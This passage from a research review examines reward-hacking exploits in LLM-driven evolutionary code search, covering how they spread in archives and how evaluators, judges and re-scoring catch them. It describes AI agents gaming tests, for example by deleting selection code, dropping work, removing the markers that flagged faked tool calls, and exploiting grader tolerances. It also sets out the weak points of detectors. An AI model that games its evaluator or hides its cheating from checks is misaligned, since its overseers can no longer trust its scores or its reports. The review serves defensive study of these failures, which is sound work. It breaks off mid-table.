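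They attribute the spread to selection, and the scores make this plausible. The highest score on the task was 21,277, while the best complete schedules reached about 4,400. A sampling rule that favours high scorers would keep choosing an exploit with that score as a parent, and no legitimate program could displace it from a cell. Both effects raise n in the growth condition R = n × p × q. The high score also helps copies take new cells, which raises q.

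But a search that kept only its top scorers would also favour this exploit. So the run shows that a high-scoring exploit can spread despite an archive, but not that the archive made it spread further.

### An exploit made by deleting five characters

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, by Pratik Poudel and colleagues, describes an exploit that won two of the four early searches. The winning programs were supposed to discard stored data but kept all of it.

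A legitimate program in these searches scores each stored item, then rearranges the items so that the k best come last and selects them with `[-k:]`. In both exploits, the language model had deleted `[-k:]`, so the program returned every item. The evaluator didn't check the length of the list.

The archive was poorly suited to protecting the legitimate parents of these programs. Its descriptor measured a program's length and how much its code differed from that of other programs. Deleting five characters hardly changes either, so unless the model made other large changes in the same edit, the exploit would land in its parent's cell and replace the parent.

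Later copies of the exploit could spread more easily. Once a program returns every item, the model can rewrite the formula that scores the items without lowering the program's score. Some of these rewrites would change the code enough to reach new cells. OpenEvolve also favoured recent, high-scoring parents, which would have given a new exploit an extra advantage. These are predictions from the search rules. Poudel and colleagues identify the winning programs but do not count the descendants that carried the exploit.

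The two searches were separate runs, so the exploit did not pass from one to the other, and the language model must have made the same deletion at least twice. In the transaction-scheduling run, by contrast, copying explains the repetition. A count pooled across runs therefore can't measure spread.

The same exploit reappeared in a later run with 12 islands and 1,500 iterations, which took about three weeks. This time the researchers started from a program in which the model was supposed to change only the scoring formula, not the code that selected items. At iteration 1073, the best program was legitimate and scored 90.7 in the larger of its two tests, close to the 91.2 of the best rule the team had found in other work.

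By iteration 1264, a program that scored 95.6 had overtaken the legitimate program. The model had removed the same five characters from the protected code, and OpenEvolve did not prevent this edit. Poudel and colleagues traced the two programs to separate lineages on different islands, so the exploit did not descend from the legitimate program, whose ancestors had kept the protected code intact only by chance. On another island, the model had already rewritten a different protected section, cutting a data structure from 22 fields to 5.

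Poudel and colleagues write that the search discarded the legitimate program, which counts against the view that archives preserve legitimate solutions. They still had a record of the program and reported it as the result of the run, but they don't say which program replaced it. The exploit or a copy of it may have migrated to the same island and taken the cell.

The exploit beat the legitimate program by about five points, a small lead compared with the one in transaction scheduling. The lead was limited because no program can do much better than leaving the data uncompressed. Even a small lead is enough to win a cell, and anyone hoping for an improvement of that size would have had no reason to doubt the higher final score. The researchers became suspicious because the score matched the uncompressed model's.

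They planned three of these long runs, but two stalled before saving any results. One run isn't enough to tell how often an exploit overtakes a good legitimate program, or how long the legitimate program usually survives.

### What AlphaEvolve users saw

The 11 mathematicians interviewed for *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The participants typically started with a short exploratory experiment, watched how it developed, and restarted it with a modified setup.

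Stopping a run when the leading program turns out to exploit the evaluator makes spread hard to observe, because no one sees how many more copies the search would have made. If people restart from the original program, the old copies disappear, but the model can find the exploit again unless they have fixed the evaluator.

Records exist that could show how exploits spread. AlphaEvolve's interface displays a tree of programs and their descendants, and the researchers stored the trees from all the experiments. But their study is about how mathematicians work with the system. It doesn't report how often exploits occurred or trace them through the trees, so it can't show whether exploits usually spread or remain isolated.

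*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experience at Google DeepMind. The researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve a method for writing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful answers despite its safeguards. In some early runs, the search produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers running the model, and the evaluator counted the missing responses as successes. Counting them as failures reduced the problem. The researchers found that surprising failures like this were common, but they don't report how many programs shared the exploit.

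Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The search tested about 2,500 designs. They believe that a large early improvement came partly from random variation in training, and the final designs improved less on new data than their search scores had suggested. This resembles the lucky elites in robotics, and the researchers used a similar remedy, training each design several times before scoring it.

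Late in the search, the best programs also began to contain strange comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". The researchers suspect that these came from one of their own prompts, which asked the model for a crazy idea that nobody else would think of. If so, programs could have acquired the comments without copying them from one another. A shared prompt can't explain the 69 copies in the transaction-scheduling run in the same way, because the runs without exploits used the same task description.

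### An archive that keeps every working agent

An exploit can also stay in an archive without spreading. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that evolves coding agents, each made up of a language model and the software that lets it edit and run code. An agent produces a child by rewriting its own software. The archive has no cells and no descriptor, so it isn't a quality-diversity archive in the strict sense. It adds every child that runs and can still edit code, whatever its score, and never removes one.

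In one experiment, the team tried to stop the agents from faking tool use. The language model sometimes wrote out a tool command and an invented result without running anything. The evaluator detected this by checking the model's own text for special markers. The agent's software added these markers whenever it really used a tool, so they appeared in the model's own text only when the model was imitating a tool call.

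One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after two modifications. It had been told not to change the markers that the evaluator used to detect fake tool calls, but it removed the code that recorded them, so the fake calls went undetected. The best agent that Zhang and colleagues describe as free of this exploit scored 1.67.

Under the archive's rules, the cheating agent would have stayed there permanently as long as it could still edit code. Whether it could have had children depends on how the system selects parents. An agent with a score of a, on a scale from 0 to 1, and c working children has the weight

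w = 1 / [(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) · (1 + c)]

The system picks parents in proportion to this weight, but never picks an agent with a perfect score. If the same rule applied in the tool-use experiment, the cheating agent had no children. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they adapted the rule to scores between 0 and 2, and their discussion of the case mentions no descendants. The case is therefore evidence that an archive can preserve an exploit, but not that the exploit spread.

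Under the formula, an archive could also slow the spread of an exploit with a nearly perfect score. An exploit that scored 0.95 would start with about twice the weight of a legitimate agent that scored 0.5 and had no children. After one working child, the exploit's weight would halve and fall just below that of the legitimate agent. No single agent would dominate for long, but the exploit might still spread through its children, which could also become parents.

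### Comparisons with and without an archive

To find out whether archives make exploits spread, researchers would need to run the same search with and without an archive and count the exploits in both. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Oved and colleagues generated independent samples without an archive and applied the same checks to them, but they don't report how many contained exploits. That number would show how often the model finds an exploit on its own, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of the archive, because independent sampling also removes selection and inheritance.

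Some studies have removed the archive from a search but measured only performance. In the main Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, the full system solved 50.0% of the tasks on a software repair benchmark. A version without an archive, which always modified its latest working agent, solved 23.0%, and a version that always modified the best agent so far solved 39.7%. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports that sampling parents by weight worked better than random search or hill climbing, which builds on the best program. These results explain why designers want to keep archives, but they don't show which version would contain more exploits.

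Judging by its rules, a search without an archive could be very vulnerable to exploits. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes a method that keeps only one program. In each round, the language model makes 64 or 512 separate edits to that program, and the best result replaces it if it scores at least as well. An exploit that became the kept program would be the parent of every new program until another program matched its score. The method also keeps the program's old score without testing it again, so a lucky result can persist, as it can in standard MAP-Elites. An archive should therefore limit an exploit's spread better when the exploit has the highest score. Hill sampling should do better against a weak exploit, because it would discard the exploit at once, while an archive might keep it.

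The closest controlled comparison uses a language model that proposes changes to its own training. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) reports that, without an archive, templates with slightly higher accuracy came to dominate the training data. With an archive, accuracy rose and then declined as the model trained itself on an increasingly narrow set of proposals. The paper suggests that an archive needs explicit pressure for novelty to prevent this narrowing. These were ordinary proposals rather than reward exploits, but the results show that proposals with a small advantage can spread with or without an archive.

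The cache-eviction searches varied the number of islands, but they don't settle the question either. An earlier search with 3 islands produced no winning exploit, whereas two of the four searches with 9 or 12 islands did. However, the researchers also changed the population size and migration settings, and in most cases the randomness of the model's output. They ran each combination only once, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

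A fair comparison would also have to control how the model edits programs. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a study of program search for computer systems, reports that exploits became more frequent and harder to notice when the model could rewrite whole files instead of making limited edits. In one case, the model balanced the load among the components of a system by giving 97% of them zero weight. Limited edits can still produce exploits, since deleting five characters was enough in the cache-eviction searches. What the model can see also matters, as Zhang and colleagues found that their agents cheated more often when they could see the functions that checked for fake tool calls.

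Comparing search with and without the archive would take many runs where exploits are rare. If removing the archive doubled the share of transaction-scheduling runs won by an exploit, from 2.5% to 5%, detecting the change with 80% probability at the 5% significance level would take about 900 runs of each version. On PRISM, where exploits won 18% of runs, about 90 of each would be enough to detect a doubling. To study spread alone, researchers could start every run with the same known exploit and count its descendants, rather than wait for the model to discover it.

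## Whether later programs build on exploits

Counting an exploit's descendants shows how far it spread, but not whether any of them did something new with it. A descendant can turn out in four ways, which these hypothetical extensions of real exploits illustrate:

- It copies the exploit unchanged. A program that schedules 3 of 300 transactions has a child that also schedules 3 but uses different variable names.
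- It refines the exploit. A program that leaves 45 transactions out of one workload has a child that leaves out nearly all of them.
- It reuses part of the exploit for a different one. A program searches the running functions for the evaluator so that it can test its answers, and its child uses the same search to overwrite its own score.
- It becomes a legitimate solution. A child of an incomplete scheduler restores the missing transactions and keeps a good method of ordering them.

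Any of these outcomes makes an exploit a stepping stone except copying alone, which leads to nothing better or different. An exploit can also be a dead end, and in Nilsen's Tomato Watering world, easy tampering may even have slowed progress on the intended task.

Ancestry alone can't show that a later program needed the exploit. The language model may have discarded the exploit's code and written something it would have written from any parent. The same doubt applies to the exploits that Ofria and Krčah saw after their repairs.

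### How researchers identify stepping stones

Most research on stepping stones in archives concerns legitimate solutions. In *MAP-Elites Enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics*, Nordmoen, Veenstra and colleagues (2021) evolved simulated robots built from up to 20 modules and scored them on how far they travelled. They compared MAP-Elites with a search for distance alone and with a search that treated distance and diversity as separate objectives. They ran each method 30 times, with 100,000 evaluations per run. The MAP-Elites grid sorted robots by their numbers of fixed and moving modules.

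The team placed all of each robot's ancestors on the same grid, keeping the best one in each cell. They then calculated coverage (the number of filled cells) and the QD-score (the sum of the scores in those cells). If a robot has three ancestors that scored 2, 3 and 6, and the first two share a cell, its ancestry has a coverage of 2 and a QD-score of 9.

Robots from MAP-Elites had ancestries with higher coverage and QD-scores than robots from the other searches. Robots from the search for distance alone had far more ancestors, but those ancestors covered only a small part of the grid. MAP-Elites also produced the best robots, and a linear model using only the two ancestry measures explained about 91% of the variation in the best distance.

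That figure is a correlation, and part of it may reflect the passage of time, because ancestries and distances both tend to grow during a run. An archive also doesn't guarantee better results. An earlier study by the same team found no measurable difference in performance between the three methods. The team credits the later improvement to a selection rule that favours parents whose children enter the archive.

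A further experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. Nordmoen and colleagues moved the final populations from three search methods to two harder terrains and continued the searches for 50,000 evaluations. MAP-Elites did best when each method started from its own population, but all three did about equally well when they started from the MAP-Elites population. The starting robots therefore affected what the other two methods could reach, but because the experiment replaced whole populations, it doesn't show which robots were the stepping stones.

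Nadizar, Rusin and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Stepping Stones in MAP-Elites*, used a measure that can pick out individual stepping stones. They drew each search as a network, in which the nodes are places the search visited and the links are moves between them. They then defined stepping stones using betweenness centrality, which measures how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes. In its standard form, the betweenness of a node v is

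b(v) = Σ σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ

where σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths from node s to node t, σₛₜ(v) is the number of those that pass through v, and the sum covers all pairs of other nodes.

A comparison of MAP-Elites with an ordinary genetic algorithm on a robot navigation task, using polynomials, neural networks and symbolic formulas as controllers, found clearer evidence of stepping stones in MAP-Elites, particularly for more "direct" and "local" representations. In a local representation, small changes to a controller usually cause small changes in its behaviour. Program code often isn't local. For example, deleting five characters turned a legitimate cache-eviction program into an exploit. Stepping stones may therefore be harder to see in program search. High betweenness also wouldn't prove that an exploit was necessary, since the search might have reached the later programs without it.

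*Many-objective Optimization via Voting for Elites* (2023) tested how much movement between cells matters by restricting it in an archive of images, where each cell has its own subset of objectives for scoring them. With five objectives per cell, the best images scored 1.19 overall when a child could replace the elites of any number of cells, 1.18 when it could replace only one, and 1.09 when it couldn't move to another cell. Successful children tended to land in cells that shared objectives with their parent's cell. If exploits behave the same way, an exploit of one objective should spread most easily to other cells that use that objective.

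Two other findings suggest that tricks could move between cells. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018) reports that good solutions in different cells often share many traits, even when they look very different. Mouret and Clune found that the direct parents of elites tended to come from nearby parts of the grid, so a trick might need several generations to reach a distant cell.

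### Images that fooled a classifier

The most direct evidence that exploits can lead to other exploits comes from the image experiment that Lehman described. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used MAP-Elites with one cell for each of the 1,000 kinds of object that an image classifier could recognise. A new image replaced the current champion in every class where the classifier gave it a higher confidence score. A descendant of a lizard champion could therefore become the champion for baseballs.

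The researchers had hoped for recognisable pictures but mostly got patterns that people couldn't identify, although some resembled their class once people knew the class. The classifier's median confidence reached 88.1% after 5,000 generations when small networks generated the patterns, but only 21.6% after 20,000 generations when the search set each pixel separately.

Many of the images for different classes shared ancestry. Nguyen and colleagues describe them as "related to each other phylogenetically" and say this led to similar images for closely related classes. In one run, three kinds of lizard shared one type of image and three kinds of small, fluffy dog shared another. Other runs produced different types for the same classes. If only one type of image could fool the classifier into seeing a lizard, every run should have found that type, so the similarity within a run points to inheritance.

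The related images can't all have been unchanged copies. The classifier's confidences add up to 100%, so no image can score above 50% in two classes at once. The image must therefore have changed in any lineage that produced high-confidence champions in several classes.

However, two related champions may share an ancestor without either descending from the other. That ancestor may have barely fooled the classifier, because an image could win a class with very low confidence early in a run. The paper doesn't trace lineages or count how often they crossed from one class to another. It also reports, without showing the data, that evolving images for one class at a time gave the same results less efficiently. Images from other classes may therefore have saved computing time without being necessary to fool the classifier.

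The exploits also show signs of refinement. Many of the images repeated a pattern, and removing the extra copies often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly. The repetition had made the exploit a little stronger, although the networks that drew the images tend to produce repeated patterns anyway.

The team also retrained a classifier of handwritten digits to recognise fooling images. After 15 rounds, evolution still produced images that the classifier labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. Each round used new evolutionary runs, so the result shows that the search could easily find exploits again, but not that later images built on earlier ones.

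*AI-GAs* (2019) makes a stronger claim about stepping stones when it looks back at the Innovation Engine, which also evolved images for many classes at once. It reports that innovations in one class spread rapidly to many others and became the foundation for further innovations. It also describes moving between classes as essential for avoiding dead ends, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had found this unnecessary. The difference may arise because making a recognisable picture is harder than fooling a classifier, so the search relies more on other classes.

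*Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, by Lehman, Risi and Clune, extended the method to three-dimensional objects. The researchers added cells for general categories such as "dog", whose score was the sum of the classifier's confidences for all the breeds. This raised the average confidence, which fits the idea that a general dog can be a stepping stone to a particular breed. Letting the search change the background colour also helped. The researchers had suspected that a classifier might recognise a fish only against blue. If so, changing the background could raise confidence without improving the object.

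They also asked 23 people to rank images by how closely they resembled a given class. People generally ranked the images in the same order as the classifier, and never collectively preferred an object evolved for a different class. This is a fairly weak test, but it suggests that many of the high-scoring images had some intended value. When one champion in such an archive descends from another, one exploit didn't necessarily lead to another.

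### Indirect evidence from coding agents

Answering similar questions about programs requires full records of the programs a search produces. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of such records, EvoTrace, with 121 runs of 100 iterations each. The runs cover four search systems, five language models and 16 tasks from mathematics and programming contests. EvoTrace stores each program's code, parent, prompt and score. The researchers sorted the edits into nine types, but none was for exploits, so the dataset offers only indirect evidence about whether exploits accumulate.

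The lineages that led to the best programs were short, with a median of 4 steps from the starting program on the contest tasks and 6 on the mathematics tasks. This suggests little room for long chains of exploits. Suppose an elaborate exploit needs three improvements in order, and each edit has a 10% chance of supplying the next one. A lineage of 4 edits would complete the exploit about 0.4% of the time, one of 6 edits about 1.6%, and one of 15 edits about 18%. Selection would raise these figures, because a search keeps and extends the lineages that improve.

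Short lineages don't rule out accumulation, though. A language model can make several changes in one edit and use code from inspiration programs that don't appear in the lineage. Longer searches may also produce longer lineages. AlphaEvolve's improvements to matrix multiplication took 15 mutations.

Much of the progress in EvoTrace came from adjusting numbers, which was the most common type of edit. When Pelleriti and colleagues took mathematics programs from the middle of a run and tuned their constants automatically, 13 of 15 matched or beat the run's final best score. Exploits may develop differently from these ordinary programs, but if they develop in the same way, later programs will more often refine an exploit than turn it into a different one.

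Deleted code also often comes back. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added matched lines it had deleted earlier in the lineage, usually about five iterations before. This share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. According to an appendix, the figure includes comments and lines that match only if numbers are ignored, so the share of working code that returns exactly may be lower.

Deleted code that later returns could bring back an exploit, but this too is an inference, since nobody checked the returning lines for exploits. Returning code could also remove an exploit. In the cache-eviction searches, restoring the deleted line would repair the program. The exploit would then have a legitimate descendant, although that descendant might be no better than the program was before the deletion.

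The clearest sign of undeserved scores in EvoTrace is overfitting, or doing well on the tests used in the search but not on others. On the contest tasks, the search used scores from public tests, and the researchers later checked 30 combinations of search system and problem on private tests. In nine of them, the private score was lower at the end of the run than at the start, even though the public score had risen, and in three of those nine the drop was more than 200 rating points. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the private tests while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610.

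A program that overfits the public tests is a mild exploit, because it benefits from their limited range. Such an advantage could build up over many small edits. The published figures can't show whether it did, because they compare only the start and end of each run. They also follow successive best programs, which aren't necessarily parent and child.

### Removing an exploit and replaying the run

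No published study seems to have removed an exploit from an archive and replayed the search, but such a test could work as follows:

1. Test every program in a recorded run with a stricter evaluator, and label each exploit by the flaw it uses.
2. Restore the archive to the moment just after an exploit entered. Remove the exploit and put back any program it replaced.
3. Continue the search many times from this archive, and equally many times from the archive with the exploit still in it.
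4. As a control, repeat the procedure but remove a legitimate program that the search picked as a parent about as often. Removing any popular parent might change the outcome.
5. Compare the exploits and the best legitimate scores that the searches reach.

The table shows how to interpret a difference that doesn't appear in the control.

| After removing the exploit | Role of the exploit |
|---|---|
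| Stronger versions of it appear less often | Stepping stone to a stronger exploit |
| Different exploits appear less often | Stepping stone to other exploits |
| The best legitimate score falls | Stepping stone to legitimate solutions |
| The best legitimate score rises | Obstacle to legitimate solutions |
| Nothing changes clearly | No sign that the search needed it |

Pelleriti and colleagues have built software called EvoReplay that could help test whether later programs build on exploits. It can rerun a saved prompt, change the context the model sees, or remove parts of a program. In one experiment, they took 36 prompts that had each produced a new best program and reran each prompt ten times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the typical new program still reached 76% of the original score. A single replay could therefore differ from the original run by chance.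 Each replay also covered only one step, whereas testing for accumulation requires continuing the search.

The two sets of searches may also end up looking alike if the model soon rediscovers the removed exploit, even if later programs build on it. Researchers could run a third set in which the evaluator rejects that exploit throughout. This would show whether different exploits or legitimate solutions depend on it, but not whether stronger versions of it do, since the evaluator would reject those too.

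The smaller the exploit's effect on later programs, the more replays are needed to detect it. Suppose a different exploit later appears in 60% of replays that keep the original exploit and 30% of replays that remove it. Detecting this difference with 80% probability at the 5% significance level would take about 42 replays of each kind. If each replay lasted 50 iterations, the 84 replays would need about 5,600 language model calls at EvoTrace's typical rate, under a third of the 18,400 used to build the dataset. If removal lowered the rate only from 60% to 50%, the test would need about 390 replays of each kind and more than 50,000 calls, not counting the control.

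## Removing exploits from an archive, and what removal costs

The preservation of exploits in archives would matter much less if developers could remove them easily. How much work removal takes depends mostly on whether anyone knows which flaw the exploits use. If developers know the flaw, they can repair the evaluator, re-score the archive, trace the exploits' descendants and refill the emptied cells. Otherwise they need a detector, and selection favours the exploits that the detector misses.

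### Old scores after a repair

An archive normally stores each program's score and never recalculates it. Suppose an exploit entered its cell with a score of 90, but the repaired evaluator would give it only 10. A new legitimate program that scores 60 in the same cell still loses to the stored 90. The repair even makes the exploit harder to displace, because new programs can no longer use the same flaw to score above 90.

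Zhang, Wang and colleagues observed a similar problem in archives built with components of OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026). Their programs had to check for permission before acting, and language models made the programs more efficient, for example by storing earlier permission decisions. The researchers then changed the rules so that a stored decision could be out of date. In 22 of 48 runs, the old scores kept an unsafe program at the top, although each of those archives also held a correct program. When they updated the scores and continued the search, no run ended with a program that was unsafe on the original tests, but three ended with one that was unsafe on a separate set.

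These programs had been correct until the rules changed, so they weren't exploits. All 22 came from runs with one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the rate may not carry over to other searches. But an archive has the same problem after a repair to its evaluator, because its scores come from the old version.

### Re-scoring the archive

The thorough remedy is to empty the grid, run every stored program through the repaired evaluator, and let the programs compete for cells again. If the repair also changes the descriptors, some programs will land in the same cell, leaving fewer elites than before.

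In *Dynamic Quality-Diversity Search*, Gallotta, Liapis and Yannakakis (2024) measured the effect of not re-scoring an archive after conditions change. They ran MAP-Elites on a mathematical function and a simulated lunar lander, changing the conditions every ten iterations. Without re-scoring, only 73% of elites on the first task and 59% on the second would have kept a place in an up-to-date archive. Re-scoring the whole archive after each detected change raised both figures to 99%.

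They also tried re-scoring only a sample of the oldest elites, plus any elite a newcomer was about to challenge. On the mathematical task, this needed 315 evaluations to bring at least 75% of the archive up to date, compared with 1,941 for full re-scoring. On the lander task, it reached that level after only about half of the changes. Partial re-scoring is a risky way to remove exploits because an exploit in a rarely visited cell may go a long time without a challenger.

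Full re-scoring is often practical after a single repair. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* advises AlphaEvolve users to keep each evaluation to about ten minutes or less. At ten minutes each, an archive of 40 programs takes just under seven hours to re-score one at a time, and an archive of 1,000 takes about a week. Running evaluations in parallel shortens the wait, and re-scoring doesn't require the language model to write new programs.

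Re-scoring the archive can't restore legitimate programs that exploits have already replaced, so developers also need to re-score the programs in the search's log.

### Tracing descendants and refilling cells

Re-scoring lowers the score of any descendant that still benefits from the repaired flaw, but it doesn't reveal descendants that contain the exploit without using it during the tests. For example, a scheduler might place all 300 test transactions but contain code that drops transactions from larger workloads.

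Developers can find such programs by listing every program that had a known exploit as a parent or an inspiration, repeating this for each program on the list, and testing the whole family on inputs that the evaluator doesn't use. Searching the code for the trick helps when the trick is a recognisable function, but the cache-eviction exploit consisted of five missing characters. Deleting the whole family would be simpler, but it would also remove descendants that had become legitimate.

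Restarting the search with a repaired evaluator avoids inherited exploits, but the search may rediscover the trick. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) tested this with methods that evolve written guidance for language models. Under one faulty grader, giving values instead of formulas raised scores by about 30 percentage points, and this trick emerged in all eight runs of one method with one small model. After the researchers repaired the grader and restarted, only 2 of the 12 evolved texts produced the behaviour, although half of them contained the rule. This suggests that a search can pick up the wording of a trick even when the trick no longer raises scores, so finding it in a program's text doesn't prove that the program exploits anything.

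Once developers remove an exploit, they must decide what goes in its cell. If they leave the cell empty, a weak exploit of another flaw may take it. It is better to fill the cell with the best legitimate program from the log, provided that program passes the new tests. If no logged program qualifies, developers can ask the model to write one by editing an existing program. Zhang and colleagues found that editing the original correct program restored safety more often than editing the failed one, though the advantage varied between models.

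Sources disagree about whether a faulty program should get any credit. *Let the Barbarians In* recommends smooth scores, which let a search improve in small steps. By that reasoning, a scheduler that omits transactions should get a low score, so that a later program can restore them and keep a good ordering method. Google Cloud recommends a failure score for any incorrect program, however fast or efficient it is, and calls this the main defence against gaming. The stricter rule seems safer for an archive, since even low-scoring exploits can occupy cells.

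### Barring, deleting or storing exploits

Developers can bar an exploit from becoming a parent, delete it, or move it to a separate store. The table shows how these options differ on a MAP-Elites grid.

| Treatment | Can have children | Keeps its cell | Recoverable after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar from parenthood | No | Yes | Yes |
| Delete | No | No | Only from a log |
| Move to a separate store | No | No | Yes |

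Barring alone is the weakest option on a grid, because the exploit still blocks legitimate programs from its cell. It also doesn't protect whoever uses the final program. In another 72-run experiment, Zhang and colleagues re-tested only the programs about to become parents, and 22 runs still ended with an unsafe program, the same number as with no re-testing. Re-testing the program chosen for use reduced that number to zero on the original tests, which supports procedures like Nilsen's that check solutions from the top score down.

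A separate store also lets researchers use old exploits as test cases for the evaluator. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, did this with a language model that wrote both solutions and repairs to its own evaluator. Their system stored every high-scoring solution that a trusted outside evaluator rejected. It accepted a repair only if the repaired evaluator agreed with the outside one on more of the stored cases and still handled the required older cases correctly.

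They tried this on circle packing, where the task is to fit circles into a square without overlaps. They deliberately started with an evaluator that didn't check for overlaps or for circles outside the square, and the model soon scored 35.46 with an invalid packing. The first repair added both checks but tolerated overlaps of up to 10⁻⁸, whereas the task allowed only 10⁻¹². The model exploited that gap too, and the system needed a second repair. This method depends on a reliable outside evaluator, which may be too slow to use for every program, and many program searches don't have one.

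### Vesper's second agent

Vesper, the system Ishibashi and colleagues describe in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, checks for exploits before they enter the archive. A second agent reads the code of each candidate that passes evaluation and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Flagged candidates can't become parents. The second agent ran on GPT-5.1-codex-mini, even when the stronger GPT-5.2-codex wrote the programs.

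The second agent flagged 16.6% of the stronger model's programs on a circle-packing task when the model could consult a database of earlier attempts, and 7.8% when it couldn't. It flagged none of the weaker model's programs. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. They don't report how many flags were correct or how many exploits the agent missed, so these percentages aren't detection rates. But the stronger model certainly produced some exploits, because its top scores exceeded 10¹⁰ without the second agent.

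Detection didn't clearly improve the search. The table shows the best valid score from two runs in each condition.

| Model that wrote the programs | Database | With detection | Without detection |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | No | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

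In these figures, the stronger model never did better with detection than without it, although Ishibashi and colleagues write that detection helped it. The second agent also used part of the token budget, and the stronger model wrote about a quarter fewer programs when detection was on.

Without detection, Vesper's searches still found excellent legitimate packings. This is surprising because Vesper should be vulnerable to a high-scoring exploit. It keeps at most five programs per island and picks 70% of parents from the top 20%, which is a single program, so an exploit with the top score would be chosen as the parent most of the time on its island. The searches may have found the legitimate packings before the exploits appeared or on other islands. Two runs per condition are too few to rule out a benefit from detection.

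For the searches without detection, the researchers discarded scores above 3. Such scores are impossible because the circles' total area can't exceed the square's area of 1, so the radii of 26 circles can't add up to more than √(26/π), or about 2.88. Checking for impossible scores takes almost no effort, but it would miss an exploit that scored 2.7.

### Model judges and held-out tests

The best direct comparison of detectors is *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025). The researchers gave coding agents 154 difficult programming problems and let them see and edit most of the tests, so the agents could cheat by writing in the expected answers or changing the test files. To detect cheating, the researchers held back up to 30% of the tests, at most ten per problem, and asked language models to judge the solutions.

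Three commercial agents produced 14 solutions that passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven of these were reward hacks and three were shortcuts that worked only on some inputs. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Another three shortcuts, all by Claude Code, passed every test, including the held-out ones.

The model judges did better. On problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known hacks, and GPT-4.1 made no mistakes. However, the 308 solutions used to compare the judges contained only 12 known hacks. The researchers also didn't fully check the solutions that no method had flagged, so a hack that every method missed wouldn't count as an error. Gabor and colleagues also expect contest problems to be easier to judge than large programs.

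Newer results are less encouraging. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested models on 517 long coding sessions, 249 of them honest. The cheating sessions were synthetic and deliberately subtle. On a measure that penalises both missed hacks and false alarms, GPT-5.2 scored 45% judging sessions one at a time and 63% comparing several. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms when judging single sessions but missed most of the hacks. Models released since January 2026 may do better, but the contrast with EvilGenie shows that a judge's accuracy depends heavily on the kind of exploit.

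### Simple checks and stored coverage figures

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* suggests several cheaper checks for AlphaEvolve users:

- Reject programs that use certain functions for inspecting the running system or executing new code.
- Confirm that the code outside the editable blocks is unchanged.
- Run each program twice on the same input and compare the results.
- Be suspicious of a program that finishes in microseconds, because it has probably stored the answer.
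- Keep the scoring code in a separate file that the model can't see.

Google Cloud doesn't report how many exploits these checks catch. Among known exploits, the ban on inspection functions would probably stop the program that searched for its evaluator, and the check for unchanged code would catch the cache-eviction exploit in the protected section. Neither would catch a program that uses ordinary code to schedule only 3 of 300 transactions. Running that program twice wouldn't expose it either, because it would give the same wrong result both times.

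In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved and colleagues propose that searches store a coverage figure for every candidate, recording how much of the task the program completed. The incomplete scheduler would have a coverage of 1%, so developers could identify it and every program like it without running anything again. Oved and colleagues could do this for PRISM, the request-scheduling task, because its logs already recorded coverage. For Cloudcast, they had to re-run the winning programs, and seven wouldn't run.

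To use coverage figures, designers must know before the search which kind of completeness to record. The figures also don't detect programs that complete the whole task but cheat in another way. For example, the Cloudcast programs that understated their prices delivered all the data, so they would have had perfect coverage.

### False alarms and undetected exploits

Each extra check takes computation, though a lightweight filter can save some of it. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) reports that testing one piece of graphics-processor code on real hardware took at least a minute for compilation alone, so language models screened the code first. The work people have to do can be a greater burden than the computation. An AlphaEvolve user interviewed for *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* said that it takes "a lot of effort to close the loopholes".

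False alarms are particularly harmful in an archive meant to keep unusual solutions. A detector that flags unusual behavior might have rejected the elbow-walking robot or the compact multiplexer, both of which were valid. In Deshpande and colleagues' experiment, the three best models all flagged the same 3.5% of honest sessions. At that rate, an archive would lose 35 of every 1,000 legitimate programs even if removal required all three to agree. Google's checks could also reject a legitimate algorithm because it is very fast or uses randomness. Moving flagged programs to a separate store makes these mistakes reversible, but someone still has to review the programs.

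Missed exploits can become more common as the search continues. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of new exploits are obvious and 5% are disguised. The detector catches 99% of the obvious ones and 10% of the disguised ones. The search then produces new exploits of each kind in proportion to the number of that kind the detector missed.

| Round | Disguised share of new exploits | Share of new exploits caught |
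|---|---:|---:|
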